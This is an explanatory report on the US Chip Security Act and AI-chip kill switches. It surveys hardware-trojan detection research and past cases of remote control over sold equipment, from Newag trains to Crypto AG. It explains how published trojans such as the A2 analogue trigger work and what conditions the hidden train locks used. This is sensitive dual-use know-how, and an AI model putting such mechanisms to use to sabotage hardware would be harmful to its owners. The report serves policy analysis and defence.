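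The clause still has some value for a foreign buyer. The sponsors considered kill switches and chose wording that distances the Act from them. An official who later proposed one would have to explain why Congress had singled it out as something the Act did not call for. That is a political obstacle, and perhaps a legal one, but well short of a guarantee against kill switches. No version of the clause addresses secret sabotage by an intelligence agency.

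### Industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Other trade associations have argued that companies should first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale", and that many data centres cannot answer pings because they are air-gapped. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes both of these objections and responds to them.

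Its answer on air gaps is convincing because the bill accepts audits and company certification. On testing, it points out that companies that refuse to deploy a technology can always object that nobody has deployed it. It also cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The two sides are partly discussing different questions. A prototype shows that a chip can answer a ping, but not that hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries can do so reliably while some of their owners try to cheat. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that the company already tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres. This is also limited evidence, because Google is tracking its own chips rather than those of smugglers trying to deceive BIS.

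Even an unreliable system might be useful, because BIS has so little information now. Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters that the bureau "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let it separate chips that are very probably in the right place from those that deserve a closer look. On that view, the system could miss some smugglers and still help a small staff decide where to send inspectors.

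The infeasibility objection was stronger against the original 180-day deadline than it is against the 2026 text. The 2025 drafts already limited the first rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. The 2026 text keeps that limit and requires the department to report on costs and technical feasibility first. If pings don't work, the department could fall back on audits. Companies can still reasonably worry that an official will overestimate what their chips can do or underestimate the cost of inspecting data centres around the world.

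Trade groups also object on commercial grounds. The Information Technology Industry Council, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, warned that tracking requirements could make American semiconductor companies "less competitive". The fund replies that Washington could allow more exports to friendly countries if it could check that the chips stayed there. The 2026 text calls for recommendations from the commerce secretary on relaxing controls for chips with security mechanisms, but does not relax any itself. The drafters seem to have taken the competitiveness objection seriously, since the text also lets the secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, foreign rivals are selling enough comparable chips without them, and existing powers have not solved the problem.

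The fund's defence on privacy is weaker. The fund says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That matches the reporting duty in the 2025 drafts, but it leaves out the secretary's power to keep a record of where every covered chip is and who uses it. With that record, the government could learn a lot about foreign data centres without a live feed.

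### What Foster says Nvidia told him

In the interview, published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the Act's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". But Foster said "they never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story.

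Foster wants the bill to pass and has no document to support the account, so on its own it would deserve some caution, but it is consistent with Nvidia's actions. Nvidia had already built the location feature in Fleet Intelligence before the interview, and 18 days afterward it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Since Nvidia plans to require location checks from its own customers, it very likely believes they are possible.

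Nvidia could agree with Foster about the engineering and still oppose the bill. A company can change or drop its own programme and decide which customers to exempt. Under a federal mandate, the Commerce Department would make those decisions, and noncompliance would violate export-control law. The trade association also represents other chip makers, which may be less prepared than Nvidia.

If Foster's account is accurate, it concerns location checks and is not an admission that Nvidia could remotely shut down chips it has already sold.

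### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act has not become law. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's version was still stalled.

Senators agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into their version of the NDAA, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict their sales of chip-making equipment to China. Beijing objected to all three bills as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global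 supply chains* (2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence package and needed only Scott's approval. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal expected the package's text within days.

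Passage now looks likely, but the kill-switch clause will become law only if it is in the final text. Negotiators do change these bills, and they shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban from two years to 18 months on its way into the Senate's package. That ban would also affect who is covered by the Chip Security Act in practice. If Nvidia cannot sell its best chips to China, most of the chips subject to the act's location checks will belong to buyers in other countries.

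## Whether a buyer can rule out a hidden switch

A clause in the Chip Security Act or a denial from Nvidia will do little to reassure a buyer who thinks American intelligence agencies might secretly plant a switch. The buyer could examine the hardware instead, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the buyer receives only the finished chip, with no trusted copy of the design to compare it with.

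Engineers usually look for hardware trojans by comparing the suspect chip with the original design or with a "golden chip" that they know is clean. A Chinese company has neither. It could compare two H20s, but if Nvidia had put a switch into the design, both would contain it.

A buyer can prove that a switch exists by making one chip stop on command, but proving that no switch exists is much harder. Suppose a chip halts when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are 2¹²⁸ such numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A buyer with 10,000 chips, each trying a billion numbers a second, would need about 10¹⁸ years to try them all, and would also have to guess which of the chip's inputs to use.

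Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit does only what its specification allows, without testing inputs one by one. But Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, point out that this requires a specification of every allowed behaviour, which engineers can write only for limited kinds of design. They conclude that formal methods cannot prove a whole chip is free of trojans.

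### Functional tests

A functional test runs programs on a chip and checks the results. It will catch a trojan that is always active or that ordinary work sets off. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built a chip to show how easily a better trojan could escape. They took the layout of a simple open-source processor and added a tiny analogue circuit in an empty space, as a rogue employee at a chip factory might. The trojan works like this:

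1. It taps a wire that ordinary software seldom switches between 0 and 1.
2. Each switch adds a little charge to a capacitor, a component that stores electricity. The charge leaks away within microseconds.
3. A specially written program switches the wire so fast that charge builds up faster than it leaks.
4. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit changes one bit elsewhere in the processor, which gives the program full control of the machine.

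The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. The trojan can be as small as one added gate among about 100,000, whereas a digital version needed 91 cells. An attacker could presumably make a kill switch by connecting the same circuit to a bit that halts the chip.

The trigger program needed no special privileges. At an air-gapped site, someone inside would have to run it, but that person need not know what it does. Yang and colleagues expected their attack to be harder to detect in a more complex processor. They also expected that it could be harder to trigger, because such a processor has many duplicate units and the program might run on one that the trojan does not watch. A GPU has thousands of such units, so this difficulty would probably be greater.

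Timers are a little easier for buyers to detect. If a GPU takes the date from its server, the buyer can set the clocks of a few isolated servers a year ahead and see whether the chips stop. If a timer counts running hours instead, the chips that have worked longest should fail first. Those early failures give useful warning only if the buyer's chips differ in age and use, and not if the attacker gave each chip a different limit.

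A buyer would also need to check the rest of the server. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, hid analogue trojans in 14 sensors and activated them with physical signals, without digital access to the device. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. The more elaborate designs never went off by accident, and they responded only to signals that lasted longer than a brief factory test. Servers have temperature sensors, and protective circuits slow or stop a machine that seems to be overheating, so a sabotaged sensor might disable an untampered GPU. The attacker would still have to get the signal into the data centre.

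### Power and timing measurements

Extra circuits use electricity and slow down nearby signals. A tester can therefore measure a chip's power use, heat or delays and compare them with those of a golden chip, but the buyer doesn't have one.

The effects of small trojans are also lost in measurement noise. The A2 processor used 6 to 24 milliwatts, depending on the program. In simulation, its trojan used at most half a microwatt, while the power readings varied by up to 3 microwatts. The trojan delayed the wire it tapped by 1.2 picoseconds, in a processor with a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds.

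According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the chip. Even at the smaller fraction, a trojan in an H100 would need about 8 million transistors to be detected. Petrie estimated that a circuit that checks signed licences would have fewer than 40,000. The rule of thumb is old, and testers who measure one small region at a time may do better, but they would have to detect trojans at least 200 times smaller to find Petrie's circuit.

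### Imaging a chip layer by layer

The most direct method is to take the chip apart and photograph it with an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports how well this works on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers name each generation by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer features.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the team could not alter finished chips, so one group secretly altered the design files instead. Either way, the chip and the file no longer match. The group made ten changes to each design. In some places, one version had a standard cell, a ready-made block that performs a basic logic operation, where the other had only filler. In others, the group swapped one working cell for another. A second group ground and etched away the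 silicon from the underside of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and used software to compare every cell with the file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
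| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |

The researchers found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, an impressive result, and their software needed only two to five hours per chip. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would prevent such misses.

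Better images may not be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same photographs to find out whether the problem lay in the images or in the cells themselves. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared types that had the same width but different functions. At 28 nm, five pairs had identical patterns of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Most of the matching pairs had opposite functions, such as passing a signal on and reversing it.

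Dorschel and colleagues' improved software caught every change in the original experiment, but it could not reliably tell apart pairs of cells that look identical. To show the danger, they swapped two cells in the layout of a small 28 nm processor, though they did not manufacture the chip. The swap made the processor treat every program as fully trusted. This trojan was always active, so a suitable functional test would expose it, and a version with a hidden trigger would take more swaps. More sensitive microscopy can distinguish some lookalike cells, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

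Checking an H20 would take far more work than checking any of these chips. The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, which took 36 hours. An H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, so at the same rate one microscope would need almost three and a half years, and the H100's finer features would require more detailed pictures. A government could shorten this by buying more microscopes. There would also be more false alarms. At the 28 nm chip's rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 for analysts to check by hand.

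The procedure destroys the chip, and a clean result strictly applies only to that chip. If the switch is in the design that all the chips share, one sample might be enough. If someone tampered with only 1% of a shipment, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues it either needs a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or shows too little detail.

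Both imaging studies also assume that the design file can be trusted and that any tampering was done by the factory or by somebody who intercepted the file. China mainly worries about the American designer. If Nvidia handed over its files and every cell on the chip matched them, the buyer would know that the Taiwanese factory had built what Nvidia designed, but not whether Nvidia had included a switch in the design.

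### Searching without a trusted design

A buyer with no reference could try to reconstruct the circuit from photographs and search it for anything suspicious. AI helps with both steps. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes a deep-learning system that turns microscope images into chip layouts. It adds that researchers lack training data because taking apart and photographing even one chip is slow. Federated learning, in which several laboratories train a shared model without pooling their images, might ease that shortage.

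For the second step, Popryho and colleagues' software starts from a netlist, a list of a chip's gates and the connections between them. It rewrites the circuit in a uniform form, learns which patterns of connection are common and ranks the gates by how unusual they look. It doesn't need a trojan-free example for comparison. The largest design they tested had 9.87 million nodes, of which 171 belonged to trojans the researchers had inserted. The top tenth of the ranking contained 90% of the trojan nodes.

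That is a big improvement on searching at random, but the top tenth is still 987,000 nodes, and 17 trojan nodes were outside it. Across all the designs, searching the top tenth found an average of only 60% of trojan nodes. The test designs also lacked the built-in test circuits found in commercial chips. Those circuits are rarely active, so they can look like trojans. The method did not cover analogue trojans such as A2. *SPICED* (2024) uses a language model to look for those, but it searches the designer's own netlist before manufacture.

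The software's running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the design, so it might cope with a much larger chip. But Popryho and colleagues say modern chips can have tens of billions of gates, more than a thousand times as many as in their largest test, and a buyer would first have to recover all of them correctly from photographs. Better AI could make that work much cheaper and help explain what an odd circuit is for, but a ranking of suspicious gates would still not prove that the remaining gates are harmless.

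### Firmware and network traffic

Firmware is easier to examine than silicon. Analysts can translate its machine code back into readable instructions and look for a date check, an undocumented command or an outside address. They can also compare each update with the previous version, so they only have to study what changed. But the maker may have encrypted parts of the code, and the owner may be unable to read the start-up code fixed in the chip. Firmware analysis also cannot find a trojan that works purely in hardware.

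Monitoring network traffic is better for detecting spying than for detecting a kill switch. A chip that sends out data or requests instructions leaves a record, and the owner can see the destination and size of even an encrypted message. A switch waiting for a command may send nothing, so ten years without suspicious traffic would be as consistent with a sabotaged chip as with a clean one.

### The British centre that examined Huawei

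A government can ask for more than a private buyer, including the maker's source code. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the country's telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw its work, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

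For several years the arrangement seemed to give ministers what they wanted. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) said the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". As inspectors learned more, their confidence fell. In 2018, 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. The following year the Oversight Board offered only limited assurance.

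One reason was that the inspectors could not show that they were reading the right code. The equipment runs a binary, a file built from the source code that programmers write. HCSEC wanted to build the binary itself and compare it with Huawei's, but some of Huawei's tools could produce different results from the same source, and the build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. Huawei had supplied four products for this test, and HCSEC had not finished validating them. The board said that until Huawei fixed the process, nobody could be confident that the code inspected was the code running in British networks.

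The code was also in poor condition. One version of Huawei's mobile base-station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had six, but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Even so, a saboteur could easily hide a deliberate flaw among so many others.

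The inspections led to improvements. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei repaired all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020 and met the standard for matching source to binary on eight product builds. But the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year. The board had also explained in 2019 that a successful match does not show whether the code is secure.

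Tighter US export rules against Huawei, introduced in May 2020, then undermined the arrangement. In July, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that the new rules would leave it unable to provide enough assurance about those products. What an inspector has learned about one version of a product is less useful when the maker has to change its components or tools.

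A Chinese centre for Nvidia equipment could do similar work, finding ordinary flaws, pressing Nvidia to repair them and checking whether published firmware matched its source. But Nvidia would have to entrust its most valuable secrets to a country where it has competitors, and Washington might forbid that. HCSEC still could not vouch for its supplier's software after eight years, even with the supplier's cooperation and government backing, and a Chinese centre would also have to examine the silicon, which is harder to check.

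### Precautions without proof

Since a buyer cannot rule out a switch, the practical alternative is to make one harder to use or less damaging.

**Air gaps** stop live commands and most attacks through software flaws, but timers, expiring licences and triggers like A2's would still work. They are practical for a military laboratory or a company training a model on its own data, but not for the H20's main use in China, answering users over the internet. Staff at an isolated site must also do without remote repairs.

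**Filtered traffic** is a compromise for chips that have to serve the public. The GPU servers have no direct internet connection, and a separate machine passes them only users' requests. The owner blocks everything else, including remote access to the controllers that can restart a server. HCSEC's overseers said that similar controls in British phone networks made flaws in Huawei's equipment harder to exploit. The owner needs extra equipment and skilled staff, and loses some vendor monitoring. A request that passes the filter still becomes numbers on the GPU. If the model's weights are public, as those of many Chinese models are, an attacker could work out in advance the numbers a request would produce and perhaps use them as a trigger.

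**Frozen firmware** means staying on a version that the owner has tested and refusing later ones. This leaves flaws unrepaired and may eventually prevent the owner from running new AI software that requires a newer driver. Moving off old software can also take years. Huawei's products relied on an operating system that left mainstream support in 2020. Its British customers had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020, often by sending someone to the site. Owners of AI chips could instead install each update on a tenth of their machines and wait several months before installing it on the rest. This would reveal a delayed shutdown only if it was set to happen within those months. Neither approach affects anything that was already in the chip on delivery.

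**Mixed suppliers** limit the damage from a switch but don't prevent it. If Nvidia chips provide 70% of a company's compute, a switch that disabled all of them would leave it with 30%. The company can also use the other chips to check some of the Nvidia chips' results for corruption. But it has to maintain its programs for two kinds of hardware, give up some bulk discounts and keep enough spare capacity to move urgent work. A large training run would probably still stop, because it is hard to spread over different chips. The second supplier also has to be independent of whoever could use the switch. Chips from AMD, another American company, would protect against a secret that only Nvidia knew, but not against a government that could give orders to both companies.

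## Earlier cases of remote control in exported equipment

Buyers of trains, cipher machines and buses have also had to trust makers who kept some control over a product after selling it. The evidence of such control is strongest for Polish trains, farm machinery stolen from Ukraine and Swiss cipher machines. For chipmaking machines and Chinese-made buses, the evidence concerns an ability that nobody is known to have used. The stories about Syrian radar, F-35 fighter jets and Chinese solar inverters rest on rumour or anonymous sources.

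### Locks in Newag's trains

The best-documented case of hidden conditions stopping expensive machinery involves Impuls trains, which the Polish company Newag sold to operators in Poland rather than exporting. In spring 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, finished overhauling the first of 11 Impuls trains for Lower Silesian Railways. SPS had won the work with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 less than Newag's. The workshop followed Newag's 20,000-page manual and the train's computer showed no faults, but the train would not move. The next one failed the same way, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), and the operator had to cut its timetable.

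SPS hired three security researchers from a Polish group called Dragon Sector. They copied the software out of the trains' computers and spent months working out what it did. Different trains had different versions, which between them would stop a train if:

- it had spent at least 10 days at one of several repair workshops, which the code identified by their GPS coordinates
- somebody had replaced a certain component, so that the serial number no longer matched
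- it had travelled a million kilometres
- the date met a set condition

One of the workshops was Newag's own, but the code treated it differently, presumably for testing. The areas were small. The first rectangle in the code, beside Bydgoszcz's main station, measures about 40 by 550 metres.

The date condition contained a mistake. The software reported a false compressor failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant this to apply from 21 November 2021 onward, since the train was due for servicing on that date. As written, the condition is true only on 21–30 November and 21–31 December of each year from 2021. The train was in the workshop on those dates in 2021 and returned to service in January 2022, so it first broke down on 21 November 2022.

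None of these locks needed an outside command, so an air gap would not have stopped them. The researchers found a device connected to a mobile-phone modem on one train, and the train's computer was sending it information about the locks. Somebody could therefore have learned remotely whether the train was locked, which is a weaker capability than locking it remotely. In all, the researchers analysed 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

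Newag denies responsibility. In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?"), the company says it never introduced anything meant to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It says SPS took on the job without a licence for the control software, never asked for one, and endangered passengers by hiring hackers instead. It also argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt the reputation it needs to sell new trains.

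The company's account has shifted, though, as Woźniak (2024) shows in *Newag admits* by comparing its statements. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. The following April its spokesperson said the source code contained no locking function. But when Newag sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement, seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), it stated in the lawsuit that they had not installed any modified software. That rules out the researchers as the source of the locks. Poland's national computer emergency team found the researchers' analysis trustworthy.

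The argument about motive isn't very strong either, since Newag had just lost a contract worth millions. *We've not been trained for this* (38C3, 2024), a conference notice for a talk by the researchers, reports that operators also said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. The researchers are defendants in the lawsuit and so not neutral. The notice mentions six official investigations, two of them criminal. Legal proceedings were still going on in May 2025, when one of the researchers gave another talk, *Locks in Newag trains* (Kowalczyk, 2025).

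Lower Silesian Railways was about to cancel SPS's contract and return to Newag, but changed its mind when the researchers got a train moving 48 minutes before the railway's representatives were due to visit. Operators elsewhere in Poland then used the researchers' unlocking tool on their own trains. The tool changed stored settings but not the software, because a train with altered software would need new certification before it could run on public tracks. For the same reason, the researchers did not repair the train with the date lock, and it kept stopping twice a year. The owner of an AI chip would be worse off, because the chip itself would refuse altered firmware.

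### Farm machinery taken from Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from Agrotek, a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol that sold equipment from the American company John Deere. GPS showed that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely, according to CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

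CNN's account of the lock came from one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW found some support for it in a comment on the dealer's Facebook posts by the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment the dealer had also reported stolen. Väderstad wrote that the machines had been remotely locked. It is less clear who sent the command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credited the dealership. None of these outlets reported that a government ordered the lock.

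The lock was an anti-theft feature, which many manufacturers offer and insurers like. It stopped a thief and protected the lawful owner, so it gave ordinary customers little reason for alarm. But DW noted that critics of John Deere's control over its software worry that the same function could disable a machine for any reason. Expiring licences for AI chips would raise the same worry.

The thieves may have bypassed the lock. CNN's contact said they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to do so, and that they could sell the harvesters for parts anyway. American farmers have reportedly used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs. Someone who has a machine for months and can hire help has a fair chance of defeating a lock designed to deter common thieves.

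John Deere also withdrew support openly. The company says it suspended shipments to Russia and did not renew its dealership contracts there in November 2022. This probably affected many more Russian farms than the lock did.

### Crypto AG's cipher machines

DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to the governments of more than 120 countries. From June 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company in equal shares. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Daily Herald, found that the CIA and the US National Security Agency controlled nearly everything the company did. With their German partners, they had a say in hiring, designed the technology, sabotaged the algorithms and chose which countries to sell to.

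The sabotage weakened the encryption enough for the agencies to break it. Customers' machines still encrypted and decrypted messages. To read a message, the agencies only had to intercept it and break the encryption, without contacting the machine or making it behave differently.

Iran came close to exposing the operation. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, on espionage charges and held him for nine months until his release on $1 million bail. Bühler later claimed that the company had rigged its machines, and he lost his job after the resulting dispute, according to Coffee or Die, an American military magazine. His claims did not end the business. The BND sold its half to the CIA in June 1994, and the CIA kept the company until February 2018.

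Journalists revealed the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG in February 2020, according to Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the investigation. The secret had lasted almost 50 years. The CIA had sold the company two years earlier, so customers could no longer hurt the agency by cancelling orders.

Crypto AG is a much better precedent for Beijing's fears than the Clipper Chip, because American intelligence agencies covertly controlled a foreign supplier and weakened its products at the design stage for decades. But it is a precedent only for spying, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agencies could switch the machines off, and they would have lost their source of information by doing so. The CIA also owned Crypto AG, whereas a secret switch in Nvidia's chips would require a publicly traded company to cooperate or be deceived.

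### Chipmaking machines and electric buses

Two other makers can reportedly disable equipment their customers already have, though no public report shows that either has done so. The first is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print circuits onto silicon. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (21 May 2024) reported that both companies could disable the most advanced of these machines after an invasion. American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in that case. When the Dutch government asked ASML, the company reassured officials that it could disable them remotely, according to a version of the story in the Bangkok Post.

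All of this comes from anonymous sources, so the public cannot tell how well the method would work or whether anybody has tested it on a machine in use. But the sources describe conversations with several governments, which makes the story more credible than a rumour. TSMC, the buyer, is also part of the plan. It would lose the machines to an invader anyway, and the threat of disabling them might make an invasion less attractive. A Chinese company with Nvidia chips shares no such interest with Washington.

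The evidence about buses is more detailed, because the buyer investigated them itself. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses in an isolated mountain environment. One, a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not receive software updates over the air, so a technician would have to connect to it physically to update it. The other, a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, had a Romanian SIM card and could receive updates and diagnostic commands over the mobile network. *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*, published by EMTA, an association of European transport authorities, says this gave Yutong access to the system that manages the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus.

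Ruter found a communication channel and a path to an important system. That is a good reason for concern, but Ruter did not see Yutong stop a bus and said it had no evidence of misuse. Some coverage went further. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely, and ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses* called the SIM cards hidden, though another ScandAsia article explained that Yutong had legitimate access for maintenance.

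Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these cover comfort, the driver's display and diagnostics but not the vehicle controls. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Yutong could have a policy of never updating the controls over the air and still have a connection through which a future update could reach them. Nvidia is in a similar position because it holds the signing key for its chips' firmware.

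Ruter kept using the buses but announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and more protection against hacking. The Norwegian government began a review. Ruter said its test had taken the issue "from suspicion to concrete knowledge". The test took fairly little effort because a SIM card and an update channel are much easier to find than a malicious circuit in a chip.

### Syria, the F-35 and solar inverters

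In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in north-eastern Syria, and Syria's supposedly advanced radar gave no warning. Early accounts attributed the failure to sophisticated jamming. Bloggers then speculated that commercial chips in the radar contained a backdoor, and that someone had sent a code to disrupt the radar. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) traced the idea to those blog posts. No chip from the radar has been publicly produced as evidence.

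In a separate claim in the same article, an anonymous American defence contractor said a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into a microprocessor. According to the contractor, French companies had used the chip in military equipment so that France could disable the equipment if an enemy captured it. IEEE Spectrum, which published the article, could not confirm this. Even if true, the claim would not show what happened in Syria.

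The US military took seriously the danger of kill switches in the chips it bought. In December 2007 its research agency released details of Trust in Integrated Circuits, a three-year programme to find ways of checking chips for them. According to Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a summary of Adee's article, the results could help protect weapons such as the American F-35 stealth fighter.

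In 2025, foreign buyers of the F-35 worried that the jet had a remote kill switch. President Trump's halt to military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine set off these fears, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s*. The rumour seems to have begun on social media, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said no switch existed. Switzerland's defence ministry had already said that nobody could block its F-35s by interfering with their electronics, and Belgian officials had also rejected the claim.

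TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch, but argued that the jets depend heavily on American support even without one. Their owners share a worldwide pool of spare parts. A country that lost access to the pool could still fly its jets at first, but it would fly fewer of them as parts wore out.

Two US allies reconsidered their plans to buy fighters (Breaking Defense, 2025). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of the country's contract for 88 aircraft, citing the "geopolitical environment". Portugal's defence minister had made similar remarks earlier that month. Both buyers had begun to doubt that the United States would keep supporting them. Gizmodo pointed out that neither had mentioned a kill switch, so the rumour does not explain their decisions.

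The evidence about solar inverters is harder to judge. An inverter connects solar panels or batteries to the electricity grid, and China makes most of the world's supply. Manufacturers build in remote access for maintenance, and utilities usually restrict it with firewalls. In May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American experts had found communication equipment in some inverters that was not listed in the product documents. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented cellular radios. Such a radio could let an outsider bypass the firewall.

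Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and could not find out how many devices the experts had examined. The trade magazine pv magazine (2025) said it could not verify the claim. The American security expert Schneier (2025) complained in a blog post, *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, that the Reuters article was "short on fact and long on innuendo". An undocumented radio is suspicious, but it might be there because the manufacturer used one circuit board in several products and documented it poorly. Without the model names or a technical report, other laboratories cannot check the claim.

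American energy officials began to reassess the risk from Chinese equipment, and European governments have been reconsidering how much of it they buy. DW quoted an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts of inverters would be enough to seriously disrupt Europe's grid. It also reported that nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down any part of that grid.

### What the cases have in common

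| Case | Source of the control | Known use | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newag trains | Undocumented locks in the software; Newag denies adding them | Stopped trains in several cities | Researchers read the software after trains failed |
| Farm machinery | Anti-theft feature | Locked stolen machines in 2022 | The dealer's posts and press reports |
| Crypto AG | Weakened encryption | Spying for decades, no shutdown | Journalists, in 2020 |
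| ASML and TSMC | Remote disabling, according to anonymous sources | None | Press report, in 2024 |
| Yutong buses | Maintenance and update access | None | The buyer's own test, in 2025 |
| Syrian radar | Alleged backdoor in a chip | Unproven | Blog speculation |
| F-35 | Rumoured switch, which officials deny | None | Social media |
| Solar inverters | Undocumented communication devices, according to anonymous sources | None | Press report, in 2025 |

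The farm machinery and the buses both had remote connections that served an ordinary purpose, such as preventing theft or delivering updates. Newag's trains and Crypto AG's machines had features hidden from their buyers, in the trains' software and the machines' cipher. None of the eight cases includes a confirmed malicious circuit in a chip. This is weak evidence about hardware trojans that nobody has triggered yet, but it does suggest that a buyer should first examine the maker's ordinary access, which for AI chips means signed updates.

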